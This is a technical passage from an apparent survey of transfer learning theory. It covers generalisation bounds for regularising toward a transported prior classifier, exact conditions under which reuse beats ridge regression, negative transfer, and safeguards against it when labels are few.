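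The constants matter too. For ten classes, twenty labels, $L=\Lambda=\lambda=M=1$ and a good prior with $R_{\text{src}}=0.1$, the middle term is 2.0. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing the middle term to 0.1 takes 8,000 labels, and with that many, training from scratch may work well.

### Why a fitting prior narrows the search

The proof rests on a comparison between the solution and the prior itself. Write the objective as the average loss plus $\lambda\|W-W_0\|_F^2$. At $W=W_0$ the penalty is zero and the objective equals $\hat R(W_0)$. The minimiser can do no worse, so

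$$\hat R(W)+\lambda\|W-W_0\|_F^2\le\hat R(W_0),\qquad\text{hence}\qquad\|W-W_0\|_F\le\sqrt{\hat R(W_0)/\lambda}.$$

The solution lies in a ball around the prior $W_0$, and the ball is smaller when the prior fits the labels better. The same bound holds for training from scratch, with zero in place of $W_0$. Under squared loss with $\pm1$ targets, zero weights have a loss of 1 per class. A prior with a loss of 0.25 per class therefore halves the radius, and one with a loss above 1 gives a larger ball than training from scratch.

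A small ball leaves little room for overfitting. To measure the room, attach a random sign $s_i=\pm1$ to each labelled item and ask how well some classifier in the ball can match these meaningless signs. For one class and a ball of radius $r$, the answer is

$$\mathbb E\max_{\|v\|\le r}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N s_i\,(w_0+v)^\top x_i=\frac rN\,\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_i s_ix_i\Big\|\le\frac{r\Lambda}{\sqrt N}.$$

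The Rademacher complexity of the ball depends on its radius but not on its center $w_0$, because $w_0$ contributes the same term for every member of the ball and that term averages to zero. Substituting $r=\sqrt{R_{\text{src}}/\lambda}$ and summing over the classes gives the middle term of Xu and colleagues' bound.

The $1/N$ rate also requires a bound on the variance of the loss. A loss between 0 and $M$ with a small mean $m$ has a variance of at most $Mm$, so its average over $N$ items differs from the mean by only about $\sqrt{Mm/N}$. Kuzborskij and Orabona use this bound, and Ye and colleagues make it apply by considering only classifiers whose training loss is no higher than the prior's. Xu and colleagues use the ball but not the variance bound.

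Their proof also does not address the fact that the radius depends on the sample through $\hat R(W_0)$, while the inequality they apply requires a set of classifiers chosen in advance. A slightly larger, fixed ball solves this, because $W_0$ does not depend on the labels and its average loss on them is therefore unlikely to be far above $R_{\text{src}}$.

Xu and colleagues also analyse the graph term, which penalises score differences between neighbouring items. It turns the ball into an ellipsoid that is narrower in directions where neighbours would get different scores. They find that the complexity never rises as the strength $\beta$ of the graph term increases, and that the reduction levels off. This is where the missing cross term noted in the last section has consequences. With the full objective, the comparison with the prior gives

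$$\lambda\|W-W_0\|_F^2\le\hat R(W_0)+\beta\,S(W_0),$$

where $S(W_0)$ is the graph penalty on the prior's own scores. If the transported classifier gives neighbouring items very different scores, a stronger graph term can loosen the limit on how far the solution moves.

Such guarantees can also be derived from stability, the change in a classifier's loss when one labelled example is removed from the training set. Aghbalou and Staerman (2023), in *Hypothesis Transfer Learning with Surrogate Classification Losses*, use stability to analyse binary classification with several common losses. For squared loss, their bound on the average gap is $80R_{\text{src}}/N$ when $\lambda=1$ and no feature vector is longer than 1. With twenty labels and $R_{\text{src}}=0.1$, the bound is 0.4, so it becomes useful with far fewer labels than the bound of Xu and colleagues, although it holds only on average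 over samples. Aghbalou and Staerman's excess-risk bounds are of order $\sqrt{R_{\text{src}}}/N^{1/4}$ for squared loss and $1/\sqrt N$ for logistic loss. Ignoring constants, squared loss therefore has the better guarantee only if $R_{\text{src}}$ is below $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.1 for 100 labels.

### A smaller gap is not a lower error

None of these results proves that reuse beats training from scratch. With a huge $\lambda$, the solution is $W_0$ and the gap is close to zero, however bad $W_0$ is. The bounds also limit the risk, because the solution's training error cannot exceed $\hat R(W_0)$, so its risk is at most about $R_{\text{src}}$ plus the gap term. This protects against doing much worse than the old classifier, but it doesn't show how the solution compares with a classifier trained from scratch.

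A smaller upper bound for reuse than for $W_0=0$ does not prove that reuse has lower risk. If the risk is at most 0.3 with reuse and at most 0.5 with training from scratch, training from scratch may still have the lower risk. To prove that reuse is better, we would also need a lower bound on the error of training from scratch.

The comparison goes wrong in a small example. Suppose a score uses two uncorrelated features with mean zero. Feature 1 has variance 1 and a true weight of 1, while feature 2 has variance 0.01 and a true weight of 0. The noise in the target scores has variance 0.25, and the old weights are $(1,5)$. The old classifier's risk is $0.25+0.01\times5^2=0.5$, against 1.25 for zero weights, so all the bounds above favour it. With twenty labels, the two features have sums of squares of about 20 and 0.2, and the single-coefficient formula from the last section gives the expected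 risks.

| | Reuse | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.500 | 1.250 |
| 20 labels, $\lambda=1$ | 0.435 | 0.264 |
| 20 labels, best $\lambda$ for each | 0.274 | 0.263 |

Twenty labels are plenty to learn the useful weight from scratch, but too few to remove the old weight of 5, because feature 2 hardly varies. An error in the weight on such a feature adds little to the source risk, but the penalty for changing that weight is as strong as for any other.

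The proofs also require that the prior $w_0$ not depend on the new labels, because otherwise its contribution is not the same for every classifier in the ball. REFORM's two refitted variants violate this condition. One learns scale factors from the labels, and the other adjusts the transport plan to them. A prior already fitted to twenty labels will have a low training loss on them, but that is not evidence of a low $R_{\text{src}}$.

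Kuzborskij and Orabona's result partly covers learned priors. It allows the multipliers in a weighted sum of old models to be learned from the labels, provided their squares add up to no more than a limit $\rho$. The main term of the gap then grows with $\sqrt\rho$. REFORM's adaptive scale roughly fits this setup because, for one class, each transported weight can count as an old model that uses a single feature, with its scale factor as the multiplier. If there are 1,000 added keywords and the factors stay near their starting value of 1, $\rho$ is about 1,000. The term is then about 32 times as large as for a single old classifier, which makes the guarantee much weaker when labels are few.

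A simple way to restore the guarantee for the refitted plan is to adjust the plan on half of the labels and train the classifier on the other half, but with twenty labels each half has only ten. The plan that Xu and colleagues compute from feature distributions has a milder problem because it uses no labels, only the features of the labelled items, which belong to the training sample. Leaving those items out of the cost matrix would fix this with little loss, as they are 1 per cent of each batch.

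What makes $R_{\text{src}}$ small in the first place? Kuzborskij and Orabona connect it to an older inequality by Ben-David and co-workers from domain adaptation, the study of learning when the training and test distributions differ. When both tasks have the same features, that inequality limits $R_{\text{src}}$ by the sum of three quantities:

- the old classifier's risk on its own task;
- a measure of how differently the two distributions treat pairs of classifiers, based on how often the classifiers disagree;
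- the lowest combined risk that any single classifier attains on both tasks.

The last item is large when labels depend on features differently in the target task. The survey by Redko and colleagues lists most bounds of this family as having a term that nobody can estimate. Someone with a few target labels can skip the decomposition and measure the old classifier's average loss on them, though twenty labels give only a rough estimate.

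### An exact condition for linear regression

Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021), in *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose*, compute the expected error itself, which lets them rank the two methods, but only for linear regression with Gaussian features.

The target task has $d$ independent features with variance 1, $N$ labelled examples and the model $y=x^\top\beta+\text{noise}$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The entries of $\beta$ are independent with mean 0 and variance $b/d$, so the expected squared length of $\beta$ is $b$. The source task has the same form, with true weights $\theta$, label-noise variance $\sigma_s^2$ and $N_s$ examples. The link between the tasks is

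$$\theta=H\beta+\eta ,$$

where $H$ is a known $d\times d$ matrix and $\eta$ is random task noise with variance $\sigma_\eta^2/d$ in each entry. If the new features are $x'=Ax$, as in the earlier section on transport, $H$ is $A^\top$.

Someone fits the source weights $\hat\theta$ by least squares without a penalty, taking the shortest solution if several fit perfectly. The target learner then minimises

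$$\|y-X\hat\beta\|^2+\lambda\|H\hat\beta-\hat\theta\|^2 .$$

This penalty pulls the new weights, once mapped into the old coordinates, toward the old weights. REFORM instead maps the old weights into the new coordinates. The two agree when $H$ is orthonormal, meaning a rotation, a reordering or a set of sign flips, because the penalty then equals $\lambda\|\hat\beta-H^\top\hat\theta\|^2$. For a reordering, $H^\top\hat\theta$ is exactly what a perfect one-to-one transport plan produces. For a plan that splits features, the theory is only a guide.

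With an orthonormal $H$, the expected target error is

$$\sigma^2+\mathbb E\sum_{k=1}^d\frac{\lambda^2C_{\text{TL}}+\sigma^2s_k}{(s_k+\lambda)^2}.$$

The numbers $s_k$ are the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$, which say how much the labelled items vary along each of $d$ perpendicular directions. $C_{\text{TL}}$ is the expected squared error of one transported weight. For a source task with at least $d+2$ examples it is

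$$C_{\text{TL}}=\frac{\sigma_\eta^2}{d}+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{N_s-d-1}.$$

The first part comes from the difference between the tasks and the second from noise in the old labels. Each term of the sum is the single-coefficient formula from the last section, with the prior's squared error replaced by its average.

The best penalty for each term is therefore $\lambda=\sigma^2/C_{\text{TL}}$, as before. It does not depend on $s_k$, so one value minimises all the terms at once. Substituting it leaves

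$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\mathbb E\sum_k\frac1{s_k+\sigma^2/C_{\text{TL}}}\Big),$$

which rises with $C_{\text{TL}}$. Ridge regression, the name for least squares with a penalty towards zero, is the same estimator with the prior $W_0=0$. The expected squared error of a zero weight is the variance of a true weight, $b/d$. Its best error is therefore the same expression with $b/d$ in place of $C_{\text{TL}}$, and tuned reuse beats tuned ridge regression exactly when

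$$C_{\text{TL}}<\frac bd .$$

Dar and colleagues state the condition in terms of the noise levels, as $\sigma_\eta^2+d\sigma_s^2/(|d-N_s|-1)<b$. When the source has more examples than features, multiplying $C_{\text{TL}}<b/d$ by $d$ gives this inequality. When it has fewer, $C_{\text{TL}}$ has a different form, given below, but leads to the same condition.

The condition depends on neither the number of target labels nor the noise in them. If reuse beats training from scratch on average with five labels, it also does with five thousand, though by a negligible margin. Tuning doesn't change which method wins either, as long as both use the same $\lambda$, because the difference between their errors is then a positive number times $C_{\text{TL}}-b/d$. In this model, a shared default $\lambda$ can exaggerate or hide the advantage but cannot reverse it, whereas tuning only one of the methods can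 reverse it.

With independent features of variance 1, the transported weights have risk $\sigma^2+dC_{\text{TL}}$ on the target, and zero weights have risk $\sigma^2+b$. By the condition above, reuse beats training from scratch exactly when the transported weights, before any adjustment, predict better than a model that ignores all the features. So $R_{\text{src}}$ decides the ranking in this setting. It did not in the two-feature example because the features there had very different variances.

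The condition for reuse to win is different when the penalty is dropped and gradient descent starts from the old weights. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, by Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, analyses this case exactly for linear regression. If the labels have no noise, training fully corrects the weights in the directions that the labelled items cover and leaves them unchanged in the others. With independent features of equal variance and fewer labels than features ($N < d$), a share $1-N/d$ of the initial squared error remains on average, so the start with the smaller initial error again wins for any number of labels in this range.

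Freezing the old weights is different. Dar and Baraniuk (2020), in *Double Double Descent*, copy some weights from the source, hold them fixed and fit the others without a penalty. Let $t$ be the number of frozen weights, $p$ the number of fitted ones and $E$ the total expected squared error of the frozen ones. If $p$ is at most $N-2$ and the two groups cover all the features, the target error is

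$$\frac{N-1}{N-p-1}\,(\sigma^2+E).$$

Fitting all $p+t$ weights instead gives $\sigma^2(N-1)/(N-p-t-1)$, so freezing is better when $E<t\sigma^2/(N-p-t-1)$. With 20 frozen weights, 10 fitted weights and $\sigma^2=0.1$, freezing is better if the average squared error of a frozen weight is below 0.0053 with 50 labels, or below 0.0002 with 500. Frozen weights don't improve with more labels, so the more labels there are, the more accurate the old model must be to be worth keeping. A tuned penalty avoids this because its effect shrinks as labels accumulate.

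### The same tasks can help or harm

Let $b=1$ and $d=100$, so that $b/d=0.01$, with task noise $\sigma_\eta^2=0.2$ and source label noise $\sigma_s^2=0.1$. Only the amount of source data varies, and the relation between the tasks stays fixed. The errors in the table include target noise of variance 0.1 and assume the best penalty for each row. They come from Dar and colleagues' formula for the limit of many features, which should be a close approximation for 100 features.

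| Source examples | $C_{\text{TL}}$ | Error, 50 target labels | Error, 200 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ridge regression) | 0.0100 | 0.67 | 0.184 |
| 400 | 0.0023 | 0.26 | 0.159 |
| 120 | 0.0073 | 0.53 | 0.180 |
| 105 | 0.0270 | 1.54 | 0.193 |
| 50 | 0.0070 | 0.52 | 0.180 |

With 50 labels, reuse cuts the error by more than half when there are 400 source examples, but more than doubles it when there are only 105. The error is then higher than the 1.1 from predicting zero for every item. The number of source examples matters so much with 50 labels because at least half of the 100 directions have no labelled variation. In those directions, the solution keeps all of the prior's error, whatever the penalty. With 200 labels, the errors in all the rows are within 0.035 of each other.

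The damage at 105 comes from the source learner fitting noise. When there are about as many examples as weights, least squares can match every old label almost exactly, including its noise. The old data hardly vary along some directions, and fitting noise along them takes very large weights. The expected error of the source weights is infinite when $N_s$ is within one of $d$, so reuse never wins there. A little further away, the error is finite but large. In this example, reuse loses to ridge regression for every source sample size from 87 to 113 and wins outside that range.

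With fewer source examples than features, the shortest perfect fit leaves some directions at zero, and

$$C_{\text{TL}}=\Big(1-\frac{N_s}d\Big)\frac bd+\frac{N_s}d\Big(\frac{\sigma_\eta^2}d+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{d-N_s-1}\Big).$$

Fifty source examples do better than 105, and even slightly better than 120, because the fit to 50 has room to absorb the noise with small weights. The formula also shows that such a small source can offer little. If an old classifier for 2,500 independent features learned from 250 examples, $C_{\text{TL}}$ would be at least 90 per cent of $b/d$ even without any noise, because nine tenths of the directions would still be at zero. Real keywords occur together, so the old papers probably contain more information about the weights than this suggests.

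Dar and colleagues checked their formulas by simulation, with 64 target examples, 128 source examples and a varying number of features. When the task noise was 0.5 or less, tuned reuse beat tuned ridge regression at every number of features except those near 128, where the source task's error peaks. Training on the target without a penalty produces another error peak at 64 features. Both tuned methods remove that peak, but reuse inherits the one from the source. The obvious remedy is a penalty on the source weights, which keeps them from growing to fit the noise. Ye and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both train the old classifier with such a penalty, so the inherited peak should be much lower in their case.

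Dar and Baraniuk prove that when the source has more weights than examples, an identical source task is not necessarily the best one to copy weights from. The minimum-norm weights that fit the source data exactly are, on average, the true weights shrunk by the factor $N_s/d$, so even weights copied from an identical task are distorted.

### When the correspondence is wrong

The results above assume that $H$ is known, but in practice it comes from matching features, and some matches are wrong. The error formula can account for wrong matches if the target features are independent Gaussians with equal variance. Their distribution is the same in every direction, so any prior that does not depend on the target data affects the expected error only through its average squared error per weight. We can therefore add up how much error each kind of mistake adds.

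When the source has more examples than features, a correctly matched weight has an expected squared error of $C_{\text{TL}}$. If the plan supplies the weight of an unrelated feature, the error increases by $2b/d$, the expected squared difference between two independent true weights. If the match is correct but the sign has reversed, the error increases by $4b/d$, because the two true weights differ by twice their size. Setting the weight to zero gives an error of $b/d$, so a wrong match is worse than no match, and a reversed sign is worse still.

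If a share $q$ of the features have wrong matches, reuse beats ridge regression when $C_{\text{TL}}+2qb/d<b/d$. For the source with 400 examples, this holds with up to 38 per cent wrong matches, or up to 19 per cent reversed signs. For the source with 120 examples, the limits are 14 and 7 per cent. If more than half of the matches are wrong, reuse does worse than ridge regression even with perfect source weights.

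These limits treat the weight of a wrongly matched feature as unrelated to the right one. Ye and colleagues rely on the opposite assumption, that similar features have similar weights. Let $r$ be the correlation between the true weight of a new feature and the weight of a similar old one, and suppose that the old weights are exact. Copying that weight gives an expected squared error of $2(1-r)b/d$, which beats zero only if $r$ is above 0.5. Averaging the weights of $k$ similar old features, each with correlation $r$ to the new one and to one another, gives

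$$(1-r)\Big(1+\frac1k\Big)\frac bd ,$$

which beats zero whenever $r>1/(k+1)$. With $r=0.3$, copying one weight costs $1.4\,b/d$ and does harm, while averaging four costs $0.875\,b/d$ and helps a little. So a plan that spreads its mass is the safer choice for a word with no true successor.

Reuse becomes less dependable when $H$ is known but not orthonormal. When Dar and colleagues tried an $H$ that mixes each weight with its neighbours, reuse helped over a limited range of features per label, and its performance got worse as the number of features grew further. They also derive the best estimator that combines the target labels and the source weights linearly. With very many features, this estimator did much better than the penalty, which suggests that the problem was how the penalty used the source weights, not the weights themselves.

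For an orthonormal $H$ and a source with more examples than features, that best estimator has a simple form. It pulls the solution towards a shrunken copy of the prior, $c\,W_0$, instead of towards $W_0$. The best factor and the resulting squared error per weight are

$$c=\frac{b/d}{b/d+C_{\text{TL}}},\qquad \frac{b}{d}\cdot\frac{C_{\text{TL}}}{b/d+C_{\text{TL}}},$$

and the error is always below $b/d$. The source with 105 examples, so harmful at full strength, has $c=0.27$. The squared error then drops from 0.027 to 0.0073, which makes it about as useful as the source with 120 examples at full strength. Wrong matches call for a smaller factor. If a share $q$ of the matches is wrong, the best factor is $(1-q)$ times the one above. For the 400-example source with half of its matches wrong, that is 0.41, and the squared error is 0.0080, against 0.0123 without shrinking and 0.01 for ridge regression.

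In this model, a prior of the right strength therefore does at least as well as ridge regression on average, as long as some matches are right and the source error is finite. The right strength depends on the size of the true weights, the noise in the source and the share of wrong matches, and a user with only a few labels knows none of these exactly.

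## When does reuse do harm, and what guards against it?

A prior of the wrong strength can leave the user worse off than if the old classifier had never existed. This is negative transfer, and whether it has happened depends on the comparison. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, tie the definition to one learning algorithm $A$. With source data $S$, target data $T$ and target risk $R$, harm occurs when

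$$R(A(S,T))>R(A(\emptyset,T)),$$

and the difference between the two sides is the negative transfer gap.

They rejected two other definitions of harm. Comparing the best algorithm with access to the source against the best one without it could never show harm, because an algorithm can always ignore the source. Comparing a particular algorithm against the best source-free one would attribute harm to the source even when the algorithm is simply poor and doesn't use the source.

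### Harm compared with what?

For biased regularisation, $A(\emptyset,T)$ is the same objective with $W_0=0$ and the same $\lambda$, but that $\lambda$ may be a bad choice for training from scratch. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* uses a harder baseline, ridge regression with its best penalty. In that paper's Gaussian model, no source-free method has a lower expected error. A third baseline is the old model left as it is, which takes no extra work to keep.

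The source with 105 examples from the last section shows how much the choice matters. There are 100 features, and all errors include target noise of variance 0.1.

| Method | 50 target labels | 200 target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse, best penalty | 1.54 | 0.193 |
| Least squares on the target, no penalty | 0.70 | 0.201 |
| Ridge regression, best penalty | 0.67 | 0.184 |
| Old model unchanged | 2.80 | 2.80 |

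With 200 labels, reuse does better than the old model and unpenalised training from scratch, but worse than ridge regression from scratch. With 50 labels, it does much worse than both methods of training from scratch, though a comparison with only the old model could still show a large improvement.

More target labels also strengthen the baseline. Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers on 31 kinds of office object, with Amazon product pictures as the source and digital camera pictures as the target. They used DANN, a network that learns features that make the two collections hard to tell apart. In one condition, they gave each source picture a 90 per cent chance of distortion and, independently, a 90 per cent chance of a random label. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The source-free column is calculated from the gaps they report.

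| Target training pictures with labels | No source | Clean source | Damaged source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3 | 76.2 | 12.9 |
| 10% | about 50 | 78.6 | 32.3 |
| 30% | about 79 | 80.2 | 51.3 |
| 50% | about 89 | 84.5 | 65.4 |

Without labels, even the damaged source helps, because the alternative is guessing among 31 classes. The damaged source does harm once 10 per cent or more of the labels are available, and at 50 per cent the clean source does harm too.

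This result concerns a different procedure from the last section's regression result, which it seems to contradict. The regression result, which *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* also proves, is that the number of target labels does not change which method wins. With a summed loss, the prior's influence fades as labels are added. DANN instead averages the loss over old and new examples separately and adds the two averages, so the old examples keep their full influence however many new labels there are. That probably explains much of the harm in the bottom rows.

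### Four sources of harm

Reusing the three-weight classifier from earlier, with old weights $(2,-1,0.5)$, can go wrong in several ways. For independent features of equal variance, a prior does harm when it is farther from the right weights than zero is, by the condition in the last section. The last two columns of the table give the squares of these two distances.

| What went wrong | Prior | Right weights | Distance of prior | Distance of zero |
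|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan swapped two features | $(-1,2,0.5)$ | $(2,-1,0.5)$ | 18 | 5.25 |
| The labelling rule changed | $(2,-1,0.5)$ | $(0.5,-1,0.5)$ | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Too few old examples, noisy weights | $(4,0.5,-1)$ | $(2,-1,0.5)$ | 8.5 | 5.25 |

A wrong correspondence is the most damaging of the three here, and adding target labels may correct it only slowly. *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (2025) maps data from one monitored structure onto another, then adds target labels step by step. For one pair of structures, the worst tenth of the transfer runs performed worse than the target-only classifier at some stages, even after labels had been added. The paper attributes this to poor initial mappings.

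In the second row, the correspondence is perfect and no weight has changed sign, but one old weight is four times the right value. A single old weight does harm if it has the wrong sign or is more than twice the right value. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* gives the general condition that, even with a noiseless source, reuse helps only if the inner product of the old and new weight vectors exceeds half the squared length of the old one. In this row the inner product is 2.25, below the threshold of 2.625.

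A changed rule can also do harm in one region and good in another. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, analyse training on old and new examples together. At each point, a task's "vote" is the density of its items there times the probability of the positive class minus that of the negative class. If the target vote is 0.2, the source vote is $-0.3$ and the source has total weight $u$, the mixture's vote is

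$$(1-u)(0.2)+u(-0.3)=0.2-0.5u .$$

When $u$ exceeds 0.4, the trained classifier learns the wrong label for that point, however much data it has. This threshold differs between points, so no single $u$ suits them all. Similarly, no single $\lambda$ suits all 2,500 keywords.

Reuse seems less risky when only the inputs change. When Wang and colleagues distorted every source picture but kept the labels unchanged, transfer still beat the source-free baseline by 6.5 points with 30 per cent of the target labels. This is mild evidence, because the two datasets they chose were very similar.

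More old data would cure the noisy weights in the third row, but its value has a ceiling if the two rules differ. Chen and Feng study linear boundaries and split the source signal into a part along the target's direction, of strength $s$, and a part at right angles to it, of size at most $\tau$. Up to constants, $m$ old examples are then worth

$$\frac{ms^2}{1+m\tau^2}$$

new ones. With $s=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, a thousand old examples count as about 91, and a million count as just under 100. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) finds a harsher limit for its own estimator: beyond an optimal number of source examples, each further one reduces the benefit.

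The fourth source of harm is pulling too strongly towards a good prior. In the earlier example of a weight transported as 1.55 when the right value is 2, the best $\lambda$ was about 1.2. With two labelled items of feature value 1, reuse beats well-tuned training from scratch for any $\lambda$ up to about 5.9. With twenty items the limit is about 2.6. A default of $\lambda=5$ therefore helps with two items but does harm if left unchanged at twenty. At $\lambda=100$ with twenty items, the squared error is eleven times that of training from scratch.

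### Tuning the pull

If $\lambda$ can do this much damage, the obvious response is to choose it on labels that the fit has not used. With few labels, leave-one-out error wastes the least: remove one item, train on the rest, test on the removed item, and average over all items. Aghbalou and Staerman point out that penalised training has a closed form for this, so nobody has to train $N$ times. For squared loss, let $e_i$ be the training error on item $i$ after one fit to all the labels. The leave-one-out error is

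$$\frac{e_i}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=\frac1N+\tilde x_i^\top(\tilde X^\top\tilde X+\lambda I)^{-1}\tilde x_i .$$

The number $h_i$ measures how strongly item $i$ influences its own prediction. With $h_i=0.4$, a training error of 0.3 becomes a leave-one-out error of 0.5. The formula assumes that $W_0$ was computed without the labels. For REFORM's refitted variants, one has to refit the scales or the plan without item $i$, or the estimate will be too optimistic.

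When there are fewer labels than features, tuning $\lambda$ alone cannot remove the source's influence, because a keyword absent from the labelled papers keeps its transported weight at every $\lambda$. The search also needs to include the shrinking factor $c$ from the last section, with $cW_0$ as the prior. Setting $c=0$ then ignores the source and gives ordinary ridge regression.

Cross-validation can fail to prevent harmful transfer even with larger samples. *Transfer Learning for Moderate-Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression* (2026) used five-fold cross-validation to choose every ridge penalty, with 400 features and at least 400 examples in each task. The transferred model still did worse than the single-task one when the source was too different from the target.

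### Keeping a model that ignores the source

A more direct safeguard is to also train a model from scratch and choose whichever model does best on held-out target labels. *Knowledge Transfer for Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) includes a target-only model among its candidates, and *Context-Constrained Transfer Learning for Tabular Foundation Models via Data Distillation* (2026) proves that a model selected this way cannot be much worse than the target-only one, up to the uncertainty of the validation step.

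That uncertainty is the whole difficulty. For error rates, a standard bound states that with probability $1-\delta$ the best of $M$ candidates on $n$ held-out labels has a true error within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2M/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the best candidate's. With two candidates and $\delta=0.1$, this is 0.61 for 20 labels and 0.06 for 2,000. The guarantee for 20 labels is empty.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, do better in theory. They first prove that, up to constants, a learner who knew which data set was less informative could ignore it and lose nothing in the worst case. Nobody knows this in advance, and a naive hold-out comparison learns it only at the slow rate $1/\sqrt n$. Their rule keeps the source classifier if its error on the target labels exceeds the scratch classifier's by at most

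$$c\sqrt{\hat q A_n}+cA_n ,$$

and otherwise uses the scratch classifier. Here $\hat q$ is the share of target items on which the two disagree, $A_n$ shrinks roughly like $1/n$, and $c$ is a constant. Items on which both give the same answer cancel out of the comparison, so two classifiers that rarely disagree need only a small allowance. The result is nearly as good as the better of the two options.

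The rule needs no held-out labels, but it needs a value for $c$, which the theorem doesn't specify. It also depends on the scratch model's error on its own training labels, which is zero with 2,500 keywords and twenty papers and so carries almost no information. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, later found a second regime in which the two data sets complement each other and both are needed to reach the best rates, so choosing one model can also discard useful information.

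Chen and Feng's selector combines source and target data first, then checks the resulting classifier. It divides the target labels into four blocks. It uses one to estimate how well the source aligns with the target, another with source examples to train a combined classifier, and the remaining two to train a target-only fallback and a rough pilot estimate of the boundary. The selector accepts the combined classifier if it agrees with the pilot everywhere except in a narrow band around the pilot's boundary, where the target labels cannot determine which is right. Otherwise it uses the fallback. However misleading the source, the expected excess error is at most a constant times $\log(n+m)/n$, which is the target-only rate apart from the logarithm.

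The theorem assumes a linear boundary and evenly spread items. Splitting twenty labels into four blocks would leave five labels in each. Chen and Feng do not show that the check is efficient to compute, and they use a simpler validation rule in their experiments.

They also prove a limit on how much such caution can help. If the old labels are systematically reversed, flipping them gives an accurate classifier, but no choice of non-negative weights on the old examples does nearly as well. For a weight matrix, a negative $c$ corrects the same kind of reversal, so a search over $c$ should include negative values.

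### Averaging and weighting several models

Averaging the scores of the transported and scratch classifiers requires no labels beyond those used in training. For squared error there is an exact identity. If the two models have errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ and their scores differ by $D$ in mean square, the average of the scores has error

$$\tfrac12e_1+\tfrac12e_2-\tfrac14D .$$

Suppose a classifier trained from scratch has a mean squared error of 0.60 and the transported classifier has 0.90. Averaging their scores gives an error of at most 0.75, so it at least halves the harm from reuse. If $D$, the mean squared difference between their scores, is 0.8, the average has an error of 0.55 and beats both classifiers. We can measure $D$ on unlabelled items, but not the two errors. Since both classifiers are linear, averaging their scores is the same as averaging their weights.

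Someone with several old classifiers, say one for each earlier year, can also give each one a weight. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* shows why having more old models helps. With $m$ old models that have more weights than examples, transfer never beats the best ridge regression if the task noise and the source noise together exceed $b(2m-1)$, where $b$ is the expected squared length of the target weights. This limit is $b$ for one model and $5b$ for three. Staying below it does not guarantee a gain, and checking it requires values that are unknown in practice. *Sufficiency-principled Transfer Learning via Model Averaging* (2025) instead learns the averaging weights from data, without prior knowledge of which sources are useful.

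Selecting which sources to use reduces the harm but does not eliminate it. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) learns decision rules from logged data and counts a run as materially harmed when the rule's value falls more than 0.010 below that of a rule learned from target data alone. Across five sample sizes with 30 runs each, using all sources caused material harm in 84 of the 150 runs, and selective transfer did so in 21. Selective transfer harmed no runs at the largest sample size, but it harmed eight of 30 at each of two smaller sizes, where help was most needed.

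### Methods with a promise of safety

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, use the term "secure transfer" only for methods whose objective or theory includes avoiding harm. They found only a few such methods, and each one's guarantee depends on a condition.

SAFEW, by Li and co-workers, starts from a scratch predictor $h_0$ and several source models $h_1,\dots,h_M$. It assumes that the truth is some weighted average of the source models, with unknown weights $\alpha$, and maximises the improvement over $h_0$ in the worst case:

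$$\max_h\min_\alpha\ \ell\Big(h_0,\sum_i\alpha_ih_i\Big)-\ell\Big(h,\sum_i\alpha_ih_i\Big).$$

With squared loss, SAFEW returns the weighted average of source predictions nearest to the scratch prediction $h_0$. If two source models score an item 0.2 and 0.8 and the scratch model scores it 1.1, SAFEW returns 0.8. That is closer than 1.1 to every value between 0.2 and 0.8, so using it cannot hurt if the true value lies in that range. If the true value is 1.2, using 0.8 does hurt. With one source model, SAFEW returns that model's prediction.

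Jamal and co-workers adapt a face detector by minimising its loss relative to the old detector's, and the survey concludes that the new detector is never worse than the old one. This protects against doing worse than the third baseline, the unchanged model, but not against doing worse than training from scratch.

Kuzborskij and Orabona's version clips the learned correction to an interval $[-C,C]$ before adding it to the old model's score. According to the survey, the method matches target-only learning when the source is unrelated. Clipping limits the damage from a badly fitted correction, but it also limits how far a good correction can move a wrong score. If the old score is 5, the right one is $-1$ and $C=2$, the corrected score cannot fall below 3.

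Wang and colleagues guard against harm by filtering the old examples. A second network learns to tell source picture-label pairs from target pairs, and its output gives less weight to old examples that look unlike the target. On the damaged Amazon pictures with 30 per cent of the target labels, this raised accuracy from 51.3 to 80.6 per cent, just above the source-free baseline. With 10 per cent of the labels, accuracy reached 49.1 per cent, 1.6 points below the baseline. The filter needs the old data, so someone with only a weight matrix cannot use it.

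### What twenty labels can show

Most of these safeguards use labels to detect harm, so, like choosing $\lambda$ by cross-validation, they are unreliable when labels are few. If a classifier is right 70 per cent of the time, its accuracy measured on 20 test papers has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/20}\approx0.10$. A five-point loss is half a standard error, or one paper out of the twenty.

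Testing both classifiers on the same papers helps somewhat, because only papers that exactly one of them classifies correctly affect the measured difference. If these make up 20 per cent of papers and the transported classifier is five percentage points less accurate, it will score higher on 20 test papers 22 per cent of the time and tie 18 per cent of the time. Picking the higher scorer and tossing a coin for ties therefore selects the worse model about 31 per cent of the time. The average loss is about 1.5 points, compared with 5 points from always using the transported classifier, but neither model can train on the test papers. Detecting the five-point difference with 80 per cent probability, at a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, takes about 490 labelled papers, or about 240 if exactly one model is right on only 10 per cent of papers.

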